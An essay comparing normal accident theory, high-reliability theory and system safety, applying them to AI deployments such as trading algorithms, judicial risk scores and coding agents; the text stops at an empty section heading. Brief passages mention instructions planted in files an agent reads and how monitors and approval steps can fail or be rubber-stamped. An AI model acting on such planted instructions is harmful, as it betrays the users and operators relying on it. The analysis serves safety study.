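# Normal accident theory, high-reliability theory and system safety applied to AI

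## Three theories of accidents in complex systems

Normal accident theory, high-reliability theory and system safety are three accounts of why organizations that run hazardous technology have serious accidents and what they can do about them. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. High-reliability theory began in the mid-1980s, when a group at Berkeley studied organizations that ran dangerous operations with very few accidents. System safety is a branch of engineering whose best-known current form is Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Since the mid-2010s, scholars have used all three to ask whether artificial intelligence is bound to have serious accidents. The theories grew out of work on nuclear plants, aircraft, ships and spacecraft, and are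 easiest to learn from those examples.

### Perrow's grid

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, he lists the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment as things that can fail. Engineers know this and add backups and alarms. Perrow focuses on cases where two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, combine in a way that no designer foresaw and get past these safeguards. He thinks a system's exposure to such combinations depends on how its parts interact and how tightly they are coupled.

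Interactions are linear when they follow the expected order of production, or when anyone present can see them coming. Perrow's example in *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition) is a crane operator whose cable gives way above a boiler, an event that is unplanned but easy to understand. Interactions are complex when they are unfamiliar, unplanned or hidden, so that operators cannot make sense of them at the time. Several design features can produce complex interactions. Unrelated parts may sit close together, or one component may serve several others and disable them all when it fails. Operators may have to infer the state of the plant from indirect instruments, and sometimes nobody fully understands the physical process. Engineers often accept such features for efficiency, as when a chemical plant uses the waste heat of one stage to warm another.

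Coupling describes how much slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to make the product, and spare supplies or staff are scarce. Designers must therefore plan every buffer and substitute in advance. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise, as when a university that loses a teacher finds another one.

Perrow drew a chart with interactions on one axis and coupling on the other. Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and military early warning systems all have complex interactions and tight coupling. Dams are tightly coupled but linear, so people can understand a failure but can't stop it. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, while the post office and most manufacturing are linear and loosely coupled. The differences in complexity are a matter of degree, because linear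 interactions predominate in every system. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a university course summary of Perrow's first edition, gives the share of linear interactions as perhaps 90 percent in the vulnerable systems and 99 percent in the others.

A normal accident, or system accident, occurs when several failures interact unexpectedly in a complex, tightly coupled system and the operators cannot understand it as it unfolds. Perrow calls such accidents normal because of the character of the system, not because they are frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Component failure accidents, in which failures follow one another along a path that someone could have anticipated, are far more common. When Perrow wrote, US nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that a tenth of them described accidents rather than minor incidents, and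 that 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

### Three Mile Island

Two circuits of water cooled the reactor at Three Mile Island. The primary circuit, under high pressure, carried heat from the core to the secondary circuit, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. On March 28, 1979, two pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had set off a false control signal. Emergency pumps started as they should, but they were pumping against valves that maintenance staff had left closed two days before. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators.

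Unable to shed heat, the reactor shut itself down, but radioactive fission products keep giving off heat long after a shutdown. Pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve was closed, because the light registered the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position. All four failures (the stopped pumps, the shut valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light) happened within thirteen seconds.

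The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of the total. High-pressure pumps came on to flood the core with cold water. The operators then saw signs that the pressurizer, a tank that needs a cushion of steam to absorb shocks in the pipes, was about to fill with water. Their training required them to prevent that, so they cut back the flow of water to the core, which made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident. Thirty-three hours in, hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded inside the containment building and raised the pressure to half of what the building was designed to withstand.

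The accident illustrates both axes of the grid. The operators had no direct measurement of the coolant level in the reactor and had to reason from accurate but misleading readings. They also could not pause the process while they worked out what was wrong. According to *Accidents, Normal*, three of the four failures had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four on its own. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog essay on the rival theory, quotes Perrow's conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

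Perrow's category of system accidents is narrow. He excludes the Challenger shuttle disaster, the Bhopal gas release, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez spill because in each case designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He argues that such accidents persist because of production pressure, investigators with an interest in blaming operators, and owners' ability to pass the cost on to the public.

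### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

If some systems cannot avoid normal accidents, society has to decide which of them to keep. Perrow used another chart to decide, plotting a technology's net catastrophic potential, from component failures as well as system accidents, against the cost of the alternatives. He would abandon technologies with great catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives, a group in which he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would restrict those that are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace, such as some marine transport and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and highways.

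A technology's place on the grid therefore does not alone determine whether Perrow would keep it. He tolerates chemical plants, although they are complex and tightly coupled. He later advised scaling down the systems that society keeps, moving them away from cities, loosening their coupling, and making their owners bear the cost of accidents.

Perrow also classified whole industries as error-inducing or error-avoiding. In an error-inducing industry, commercial pressures and ways of working push operators into mistakes and keep piecemeal fixes from working. An error-avoiding industry has arrangements that prevent or catch mistakes. His chief example of an error-inducing industry was shipping, and his chief example of an error-avoiding one was aviation.

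The wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon illustrates production pressure in shipping. Its captain had to reach the entrance to a Welsh harbour by high tide or wait five days for another, and he needed four hours before the tide to shift oil between tanks, which would raise the hull by two inches. To save about six hours, he took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands. He was running at full speed when fishing boats delayed his last turn, and he had forgotten to take the helm off automatic. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow concludes that production pressure had used up the slack and moved the voyage towards the complex, tightly coupled corner of his grid. Martin Shaw, a marine engineer writing about the tanker trade, likewise attributes seafarers' errors to conditions that the industry and the shipowner create.

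By then, aviation had a system for learning from mistakes. In 1974 a TWA flight crashed into a mountain in Virginia after a confusion over a map and an air traffic report. Investigators found that United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the same hazard through an internal reporting program, which TWA lacked. A national program followed in 1975. The aviation regulator had run an earlier one, but it failed because pilots and controllers would not support it. This time NASA supervised the program, and people who filed reports had immunity in all but extreme cases. It drew more than 4,000 reports a year. Perrow wanted the same kind of program for nuclear power and shipping.

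### High-reliability organizations

While Perrow studied why some systems must fail, other researchers studied why some hazardous systems rarely did. Karlene Roberts recounts in *Organizing for Reliability* how she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this research at Berkeley, where the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of electricity grids, among others. They used the term high-reliability organizations (HROs) for organizations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. In the early studies, they attributed this reliability to technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning.

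Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the findings to five attributes. *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) illustrates these with an organization that lacked them. In May 2000 its crew lit a planned fire at Cerro Grande in New Mexico to clear dead wood. The fire escaped, burned 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage.

Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a symptom of something wrong in the whole system. Four planned fires had escaped nearby in the two weeks before the planned burn at Cerro Grande, but it went ahead anyway. Reluctance to simplify means distrusting neat categories. The man in charge rated the burn's difficulty as low to moderate, using the wrong scale, which someone had posted online by mistake. The rating should have been moderate to high. Sensitivity to operations means attending to the work at the front line. When the man in charge asked for a fresh crew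 to keep the fire from escaping, the dispatch office answered that it could release one only after the fire had escaped.

Those three attributes help people notice trouble early, and the other two help them contain it. Commitment to resilience is the capacity to recover from errors that will happen anyway. A crew that had worked for nearly thirty hours had little of it left. Deference to expertise means decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. At Cerro Grande, a temporary dispatcher took the call for help at 3 a.m. and waited for his supervisor to arrive at seven. Weick and Sutcliffe distinguish expertise from experience because people can repeat the same experience for years and learn little.

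The case illustrates the attributes but doesn't show that they prevent accidents. Perrow complained that accident investigators find conditions A and B after a disaster and blame them, while nobody looks at the plants that had A and B and no disaster. The same problem applies here, since many planned fires with tired crews and confused dispatchers presumably go out without harm.

### Centralized and decentralized at once

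Perrow and the HRO researchers disagree most sharply about who should make decisions. Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need centralized control, because failures spread fast and only the top of the organization can see the whole system. He argues that systems with complex interactions need decentralized control, because only the operators near an unusual combination of small failures have a chance of understanding it. A nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complex, so he concludes that it needs both kinds of control but cannot have both, and that its managers will run it badly whichever they choose.

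High-reliability researchers reply that authority can shift with circumstances. They describe organizations with one structure for routine work, another for busy periods and a third for emergencies. Their favourite example is the aircraft carrier, where even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may abort a landing despite the navy's strict hierarchy.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, show why this example is weaker evidence than it seems. The sailor can only move the system towards a state that is almost always safe, because few other aircraft are near a carrier at sea. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a crowded airport may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway. To choose well, that pilot would need to know what is happening across the whole airport. Local authority therefore works where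 designers have already made the local choice harmless to the rest of the system or, in Perrow's terms, loosened the coupling.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system to see which of the two theories explained them better. By Perrow's account, Sagan found that high-reliability theory fell short. Sagan gave two further reasons to expect accidents. Organizations under uncertainty match problems to solutions almost at random, and the groups inside them protect their own interests, so training suffers and people learn the wrong lessons or none. In later work he argued that redundancy, the backup parts and second checks that HRO researchers praise, may do more harm than good.

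Perrow is not a neutral source for this result, and Leveson and colleagues doubt that the evidence can settle the matter. A near miss may show how close the system came to catastrophe or how well its defences held. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow describes a false alarm that can be read both ways. A 46-cent chip failed in a device that routed messages to American command posts, and a routine test message began to report two incoming missiles instead of zero. The test message had the same format as a real warning, and air force crews started their engines. Within three minutes, staff at the warning centre knew the alarm was false because neither satellites nor radar had picked up a launch.

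### Reliable and unsafe, safe and unreliable

Leveson and colleagues also argue that both camps mistakenly treat safety and reliability as the same thing. Reliability, in engineering, is the probability that a component does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have either property without the other.

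A system can be reliable and still unsafe. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs, software and engines all performed as specified. When the legs unfolded during descent, their sensors produced a brief spurious signal, as engineers knew such sensors would. The software, as specified, treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The designers had missed this interaction. A chemical plant can likewise run without interruption while it poisons its neighbours. Conversely, a plant that never runs is useless but harmless, and a plant with unreliable parts can be safe if its designers have made sure that no single breakdown leads to a dangerous state.

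The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because people who equate accidents with broken parts will add backup parts. Redundancy protects against random, independent breakdowns, as HRO researchers saw in loosely coupled settings. It doesn't fix a flaw in the design, and it can create false confidence. Before the Challenger launch, managers relied on a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed in the cold, but both failed. Leveson and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard, for instance by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, or to simplify and decouple the design.

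They also criticize each theory separately. They object that aircraft and nuclear weapons, which Perrow's chart marks as dangerous, have excellent safety records, while manufacturing and mining, which it does not, have poor ones. Part of this objection fails, because his chart puts chemical plants near nuclear plants, and he attributes mining deaths to component failures, which he never claimed his theory could predict. Their stronger objection is that he rates whole industries, although complexity and coupling are properties of particular designs, and engineers can choose them. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers divided the airspace into separate sectors and kept aircraft well apart. Perrow admits in a footnote that he may have placed some systems on the chart based on how often they seemed to have accidents, which would make his argument circular.

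Critics of high-reliability theory say that its researchers picked organizations with good safety records and credited their success to whatever practices they found there. Those organizations also understood their technology almost completely, changed it slowly, and had safety as their mission or close to it. Aircraft carrier crews in peacetime, for example, can cancel flights in bad weather and lose little. Most companies, by contrast, have to innovate and ship products. NASA was also under schedule pressure before it lost the shuttle Columbia, and gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline.

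### STAMP: safety as control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes). An analyst begins with the losses to avoid, such as deaths in a mid-air collision. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. In this example, the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together. A safety constraint rules out the hazard, in this case by requiring air traffic control to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Accidents happen when the system fails to enforce its constraints, whether because a part broke, something outside disturbed the system, or working parts interacted badly.

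Enforcement takes place in a control loop. A controller, human or automated, acts on a process, receives feedback about its state, and uses a model of that state to choose the next action. Many accidents begin when the model does not match the process. The lander's software registered a landing while the craft was still falling. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed the relief valve was closed because their only feedback showed the command sent to the valve rather than its position.

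These loops are stacked, with legislators and regulators constraining companies, managers constraining engineers and operators, and operators constraining machines. Orders, standards and resources pass down, while incident reports and risk assessments pass up. The structure changes over time, and organizations tend to drift towards states in which a small deviation can end in catastrophe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process, normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from safety norms because nothing has yet gone wrong. Analysts use a companion method, STPA, to search a planned design for control actions that could become unsafe.

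As evidence for their method, Leveson and colleagues cite its applications, including to the shuttle program, missile defence and outpatient surgery. In a study of NASA's plans to return people to the Moon, they found that hurrying development would shorten the schedule by less than 2 percent, because of rework, and would make the design much less safe. Such results show that the method yields specific and sometimes surprising advice. However, the evidence comes from the method's own developers and does not include a comparison of accident rates between organizations that use it and those that do not.

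| Theory | Cause of accidents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | Several failures interact in ways nobody foresaw, in a system that is complex and tightly coupled | Abandon or restrict the most dangerous systems; make the others simpler and looser |
| High-reliability theory | People overlook small failures, oversimplify, or defer to rank over knowledge | Build the five attributes into everyday work |
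| System safety (STAMP) | Controls at some level, from regulator to machine, fail to keep behaviour within safe limits | Identify hazards, set constraints, and design the control and feedback that enforce them |

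## The argument that AI systems meet Perrow's two conditions

Two short papers place AI in the corner of Perrow's grid that holds nuclear plants. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, wrote as a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as recognizing faces. He argued that such systems often run in fast, opaque networks and are therefore prone to normal accidents. Five years later, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, brought the idea to a computer science journal. They applied Perrow's two conditions to AI and added two of their own. The argument common to both papers runs as follows:

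1. Systems with complex interactions and tight coupling will have normal accidents if people run them for long enough.
2. Deployed AI systems have complex interactions.
3. Deployed AI systems are tightly coupled.
4. Therefore, deployed AI systems will have normal accidents.

The conclusion follows only if complex interactions and tight coupling occur in the same deployments, and the papers differ on whether they do. Maas thinks many AI applications already have both, and that these may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Bianchi and colleagues write that AI systems fulfil Perrow's criteria exactly, but also that current models are "not tightly coupled". Their chart puts only future AI models near nuclear plants. Their essay is most consistent if read as a forecast that normal accidents will come once builders connect models to one another and to machinery.

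Both papers take the premise about complex, tightly coupled systems from Perrow without testing it. The strength of its prediction depends on what "inevitable" means. They also use a wider category of accident than Perrow, who excluded both Chernobyl and Challenger. Bianchi and colleagues describe Chernobyl as unfolding much as he had outlined, and Maas lists Challenger among the disasters that scholars have explained with the theory.

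By Perrow's narrower standard, most of the AI incidents that Bianchi and colleagues collect are not normal accidents. A translation system turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", which led to a man's arrest. An automated system in India denied food rations to an applicant, who then starved. As the essay describes these cases, one component produced a wrong output and nobody caught it in time. This makes them component failure accidents, which can kill people even when no components interact in surprising ways.

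### Opaque models and complex interactions

Maas gives several reasons for thinking that AI systems are complex. Like all software, they contain bugs, and he cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Nobody can formally prove how a trained network will behave, some networks give varying outputs, and no simulated test covers every situation the system will meet. Opacity also hides near misses. The aviation reporting program that Perrow admired worked because pilots knew when they had come close to a crash. For some AI applications, nobody knows what a near miss would look like, so operators may get few warnings before a serious failure.

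Maas also argues that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures, because operators may be unable to tell whether an error came from a faulty sensor, biased training data, a virus, or an input that an attacker designed to fool the model. This is a loose use of the term, which in Perrow's account refers to the failure of a component that several others share. Perrow's sense suits AI better, because many products now rely on the same underlying model, and a flaw in that model can reach all of them at once, whether or not anyone can explain it.

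Bianchi and colleagues first point to the size and opacity of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its makers can't easily control its output, and its inner workings are even harder to understand. The second example is machine translation. Older systems worked in separate steps, such as labelling parts of speech and then converting the words, and engineers checked the output of each step. Newer systems use a single network for the whole task, so there are no intermediate results to check.

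These facts show that AI models are hard to understand, but Perrow's complexity is a property of how parts interact. RVS's *Perrow's ‘System Accidents’*, an aviation case study by a German research group, places this complexity in the interfaces between parts. On that reading, a hard-to-understand model may be only one unreliable component. Suppose a factory uses an image classifier to reject cracked bottles, and it starts rejecting sound ones. The interactions are linear, because staff can see the good bottles piling up and switch the classifier off, even if nobody knows why it is failing.

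The translation example even counts against Bianchi and colleagues' argument. Replacing a chain of programs with a single network leaves fewer interfaces, and so fewer places where separate parts can combine unexpectedly. Engineers can no longer check intermediate results, but that is a separate problem from unexpected interactions.

One reply is to count the parameters or artificial neurons as the parts, since billions of them interact in ways that no operator can see. But by the same reasoning, any device with a human operator would be interactively complex, because nobody can trace the operator's neurons either. Perrow's grid would then no longer separate a post office from a nuclear plant.

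A better reply considers how well the people who run the system can understand it. Perrow counted poorly understood physical processes and indirect instruments as sources of complexity, and a model that nobody understands resembles such a process. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that a system becomes less comprehensible as its AI components grow more complex and as their role broadens. The breadth of the role probably matters more. The bottle classifier can only accept or reject, so its designers can plan for both mistakes. A model that writes messages, searches databases and starts other programs can produce outputs that the rest of the system handles in ways nobody planned. The model's opacity then makes the resulting problems harder to diagnose.

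Complex interactions don't require opaque parts, either. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) studied automated financial markets through fieldwork at a trading firm and 189 interviews that they and their colleagues conducted. They found that most trading algorithms still follow instructions that people wrote, yet often interact in nonlinear and unpredictable ways. The premise that deployed AI is complex therefore holds for some deployments and not for others, and it depends more on the connections around a model than on the model's inner workings.

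Maas wrote that interpretability, the study of how machine learning models reach their decisions, was still in its infancy. By 2026, researchers could identify many patterns inside large language models that correspond to recognizable concepts, and could trace some of the steps behind particular answers. Developers can also read the intermediate reasoning that many models write out, although this text does not always reflect the computation that produced the answer. These methods make it easier to reconstruct a failure, an ability Maas found missing. But they don't prove how a model will behave, and they explain only the model, whereas a normal accident arises from interactions between the model and the databases, programs and people around it.

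Maas's point about safety devices fits Perrow's theory better than his points about opacity do. Performance sensors, automatic fail-safes and tripwires add parts that can fail silently or react unexpectedly. They can also make it harder to find the source of a problem, and they encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. Perrow made the same argument about industrial plants, and a description of his book hosted by the University of York gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The argument applies more widely now than in 2018, because companies often surround a language model with input and output filters, and sometimes with a second model that reviews the first one's actions. The added risk varies by device, since a filter that can only block a message creates few new interactions, while a monitor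 that restarts servers or diverts work elsewhere may create many.

### Where the coupling comes from

Maas bases his argument for tight coupling mainly on speed. He says that AI systems reach and carry out decisions faster than older systems prone to normal accidents, such as nuclear reactors. The problem is greatest where AI systems are connected to large networks or face competitors, as in high-frequency trading, cyberspace and war. A human supervisor who may step in but does not approve each action can be too slow to stop an error. Bianchi and colleagues add that if a model and a person err on the same share of decisions, the faster one makes more errors in the same time.

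Coupling depends on slack, however, so a fast system can still be loosely coupled. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, describes slack as time, visibility and opportunity for people to act. If a translation program processes a million pages overnight for an archive that nobody will read until spring, there are months to correct its errors. The study also notes that normal accidents happen in manual systems too and that automation can tighten coupling.

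Whether a system is tightly coupled can depend on where it is used. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, many health care organizations would meet Perrow's definition of complexity, but only hospitals would count as tightly coupled. A doctor in a clinic might read a diagnostic model's output days later and order another test, but in intensive care the same model might control a drug pump.

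Bianchi and colleagues' remedy supports this view. They discuss connecting a language model to a self-driving car's brakes and steering, and suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. The screen loosens the coupling without changing the model, though perhaps by less than they suppose, because people can get into the habit of pressing "yes". Maas cites the US Patriot air-defence batteries in the 2003 Iraq war, whose operators could refuse the system's requests to fire but approved incorrect ones from habit.

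Tight coupling is a feature of the way people deploy AI, but it is still likely, because slack costs money and speed is often the reason for buying an automated system. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, notes that complex, tightly coupled systems are also more efficient, which makes them hard to give up.

Maas's other reasons concern this pressure. Developers racing towards a release date may find it inconvenient to report a small anomaly. Companies may hide incidents because the details could reveal how their systems work. Operators want automation for speed, but also loosely connected parts so that they can improvise when something breaks. Some tools are risky by design, such as software that tests a network's security by attacking it, which is useful partly because it finds unintuitive methods and tries them quickly.

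A later summary in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists competing objectives and race dynamics alongside complexity, opacity and speed. The first two do not by themselves make a system complex or tightly coupled, but they push people to remove slack and skip checks, much as the tide timetable pushed the captain of the Torrey Canyon to do.

Maas allows two exceptions. The first covers AI whose decisions people carry out slowly, such as advice on criminal sentences. The second covers sectors such as health care, transport and critical infrastructure, where everyone involved wants safe operation and so has reason to share lessons, even with rivals. He thinks neither exception holds in competitive settings, especially on physical or virtual battlefields.

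The exception for slow decisions is sound, and it implies that coupling depends on deployment. The exception for shared interests is weaker. Agreement about safety helps people learn from accidents, but it doesn't simplify a system or add slack. Aviation has a strong common interest in safety and an admired reporting program, and Perrow still classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled. A shared interest in safety also doesn't remove commercial pressure. Shipowners don't want their tankers to sink, yet Perrow judged shipping an error-inducing industry.

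Bianchi and colleagues called the AI of their day loosely coupled because few systems passed the output of one model to another. They noted exceptions, such as programs that generate replies in several stages and models that learn from scores another model assigns. By 2026 their claim was out of date. Developers now build systems in which one AI agent, a model that can take actions through software tools, divides up a task and hands the pieces to others. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists strong coupling among the risks of such systems, because errors may grow when agents act on one another's outputs without checking them. The study uses "coupling" to mean closeness and similarity between agents, whereas Perrow meant a lack of slack. The two can have the same effect, since an error that no agent checks passes straight to the next agent. The study does not measure how often errors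 grow this way.

### Availability and incompleteness

Bianchi and colleagues also add two conditions, availability and incompleteness, to Perrow's complexity and coupling, and call the result ACCI. Availability refers to how easily people can obtain the technology. Few organizations can build a reactor, but anyone with modest skills can download a language model or write an app for a voice assistant. The possible points of failure therefore spread around the world, and many more groups have to handle the technology well. Incompleteness means that AI performs only up to a certain level and may do badly on data unlike its training data. Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 percent of the time.

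They apply the four conditions to voice assistants, citing children who asked Amazon's Alexa for songs and received pornography, or who used it to order toys without their parents' knowledge. They see tight coupling in these cases because speech recognition feeds directly into other services and a credit card. The toy orders do show tight coupling, since the purchases went through before a parent could object. But the sequence from a spoken request to an order is simple, and anyone who sees the bill can understand it. Neither case shows much interactive complexity.

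The two new conditions also differ in kind from Perrow's complexity and coupling, which describe the structure of one system. Availability affects how many systems exist, so it can raise the total number of accidents even if no single system is more accident-prone. Incompleteness affects how often a component gives wrong results. It supplies more of the small failures that could combine into a normal accident, but many of them will cause ordinary component failure accidents instead. Treating incompleteness as a condition for accidents also risks confusing reliability with safety, a mistake that Leveson and colleagues criticized. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies system safety to AI, similarly argues that many approaches to responsible AI confuse safety with better functionality. A model that is right 80 percent of the time may be harmless in a film recommendation service but intolerable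 in a braking system.

### Three deployments on the grid

If complexity and coupling are properties of deployments, it makes little sense to give "AI" a single place on Perrow's chart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that applying his theory to a particular deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions". The paragraphs below give such an account for three deployments.

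**A risk score read by a judge** is loosely coupled and mostly linear. The software uses a defendant's record to estimate the chance of another offence, and a judge considers the score alongside the rest of the file before deciding on bail or a sentence. Everyone involved can follow this short sequence, even if nobody can explain the score. The coupling is loose because there is time to spot errors or test the scores for statistical discrepancies. Maas points out that the courts limit how fast the output takes effect and that some of these decisions are not urgent.

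A biased score can still harm thousands of defendants, but it does so by repeating one fault along a path that people can foresee. A less visible feedback loop arises if detention affects whether people offend again, because its results will then enter the data that developers use for the next version of the software. That loop takes years, so researchers have time to study it. The loose coupling also depends on the judge. A judge who has a few minutes per case and adopts every score provides little slack, and a law that automatically released or detained people at a set threshold would provide even less.

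Trading algorithms have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Min and Borch describe a US stock market spread over thirteen national exchanges and more than forty other venues, where firms' algorithms watch the same public record of orders and respond to one another's moves, the fastest within millionths or billionths of a second. Traders who profit from price differences transmit price changes from Chicago's futures market to the stock exchanges' computers in New Jersey within milliseconds.

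The best-known failure of this market is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Prices had been falling all day on worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, the program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long it took.

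High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them again, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's algorithm responded by selling more (CNNMoney, 2010). Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the volume was misleading. It made the market look able to absorb more sales, when the same contracts were passing back and forth. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

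The E-Mini fell about 3 percent in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Meanwhile, computers at the New York Stock Exchange were running up to several seconds late, so firms doubted the prices they saw. Many algorithms stopped trading, as they were designed to do when data looked wrong. Orders moved to the rival exchange Nasdaq and overwhelmed its systems. With so few buyers left, some shares traded for a penny. The market lost about $1 trillion in less than half an hour, most of it within five minutes.

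The sequence fits Perrow's definition well. Several events, most of them harmless alone, combined in a way nobody had planned for, faster than anyone could understand. In *Crash Cart*, his statement on the staff report, futures commission member Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010). Min and Borch stress that the fail-safes made matters worse, since each firm that withdrew to protect itself left fewer buyers for everyone else. But an automatic safety device also helped end the crash when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds at 2:45:28. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and most shares were back near their earlier values by 3:00 p.m. Unlike the firms' separate pauses, the exchange's pause stopped sellers as well as buyers, which created some slack.

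One reason for caution about this case is that deliberate wrongdoing may have played a part. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he planned to cancel. The futures commission found him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders that day. Perrow refused to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident because he blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers, so he might have objected here too. But the structure of the market, rather than one trader's orders, explains why the fall spread across markets and why the firms' fail-safes deepened it.

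The limited severity of flash crashes is another reason. An essay on algorithmic finance in the magazine Limn points out that algorithms also restored prices almost to their earlier level. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* argues that ordinary crashes such as that of 2008 are far more troubling. Markets have rebounded within minutes of every flash crash so far, because people understood that the cause was malfunctioning software and not bad economic news. Min and Borch cite research that counted about fourteen smaller flash crashes on an average US trading day. If that figure is right, normal accidents are routine in this market and usually cause little damage. This fits Perrow's framework, which charts catastrophic potential separately because a system can be prone to accidents without being capable of a disaster.

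Most of the algorithms followed rules that people had written, so the crash is good evidence that fast, connected software can have normal accidents, but not that opaque machine learning causes them. Traders increasingly use machine learning, which may make the next crash harder to explain. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* raises the further difficulty that regulators often assume a single firm causes a market's instability. That assumption fits some failures better than others. In August 2012, dormant code at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, became active and sent out millions of mistaken orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor soon acquired it. This looks more like a component failure that tight coupling made ruinous than a normal accident.

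**A coding agent with access to live systems** also has complex interactions, and how tightly coupled it is depends heavily on its permissions. The agent is a language model with tools for writing and running code, and it can also change the servers and databases that customers are using. It can attempt almost any task that a command line allows, so it no longer fits Bianchi and colleagues' assumption that AI could not take on tasks its makers had not designed it for.

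The case for complexity rests on the agent's surroundings as much as on the model. One database or settings file may serve many programs, which is Perrow's common-mode problem in its original sense. The agent works from logs, error messages and documentation, which are indirect evidence of the system's state and may be out of date. An outsider may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Each change the agent makes also alters the conditions for its next step. Designers cannot list all the possible sequences of events in advance. The model's opacity matters here too, because an engineer can read every command and still not know why the model produced it.

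Coupling is tight when the agent has full permissions and no approval step. A command takes effect in seconds, automatic tools may copy a faulty change to every server, and deleted data may be impossible to recover. Engineers can restore slack by giving the agent a copy of the system to work on, releasing its changes to a few users at first, keeping backups out of its reach, and requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. These measures move the deployment closer to the universities in Perrow's scheme, which are complex but have time to recover. Approval requests lose much of their value if there are hundreds a day and a tired engineer accepts them all.

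The same agent can therefore sit in either half of the chart, depending on choices that its users can change in an afternoon. The argument for placing it among complex, tightly coupled systems when it has full access relies on an analysis of its structure. This evidence is thinner than the evidence for trading algorithms, where investigators have reconstructed an accident second by second.

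## What it means to call AI accidents inevitable

Bianchi and colleagues write that it is "only a matter of time" before AI has a normal accident. This could mean that some accident will happen if people run enough systems for long enough, that accidents will be frequent, or that no design or management can prevent them. The claims get stronger in that order, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

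Perrow rejects the claim that system accidents are frequent, calling them "uncommon, even rare" in *Normal Accidents*. His 1982 statement that the normal accident "cannot be prevented", which Downer quotes with approval in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), comes closer to the boldest claim, that no design can help. Bianchi and colleagues make only the mildest claim, since their advice to add a confirmation screen would make little sense if no design could help. They also think current AI is unlikely to cause severe destruction or death, although their own examples include a death in India.

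### The arithmetic of enough time

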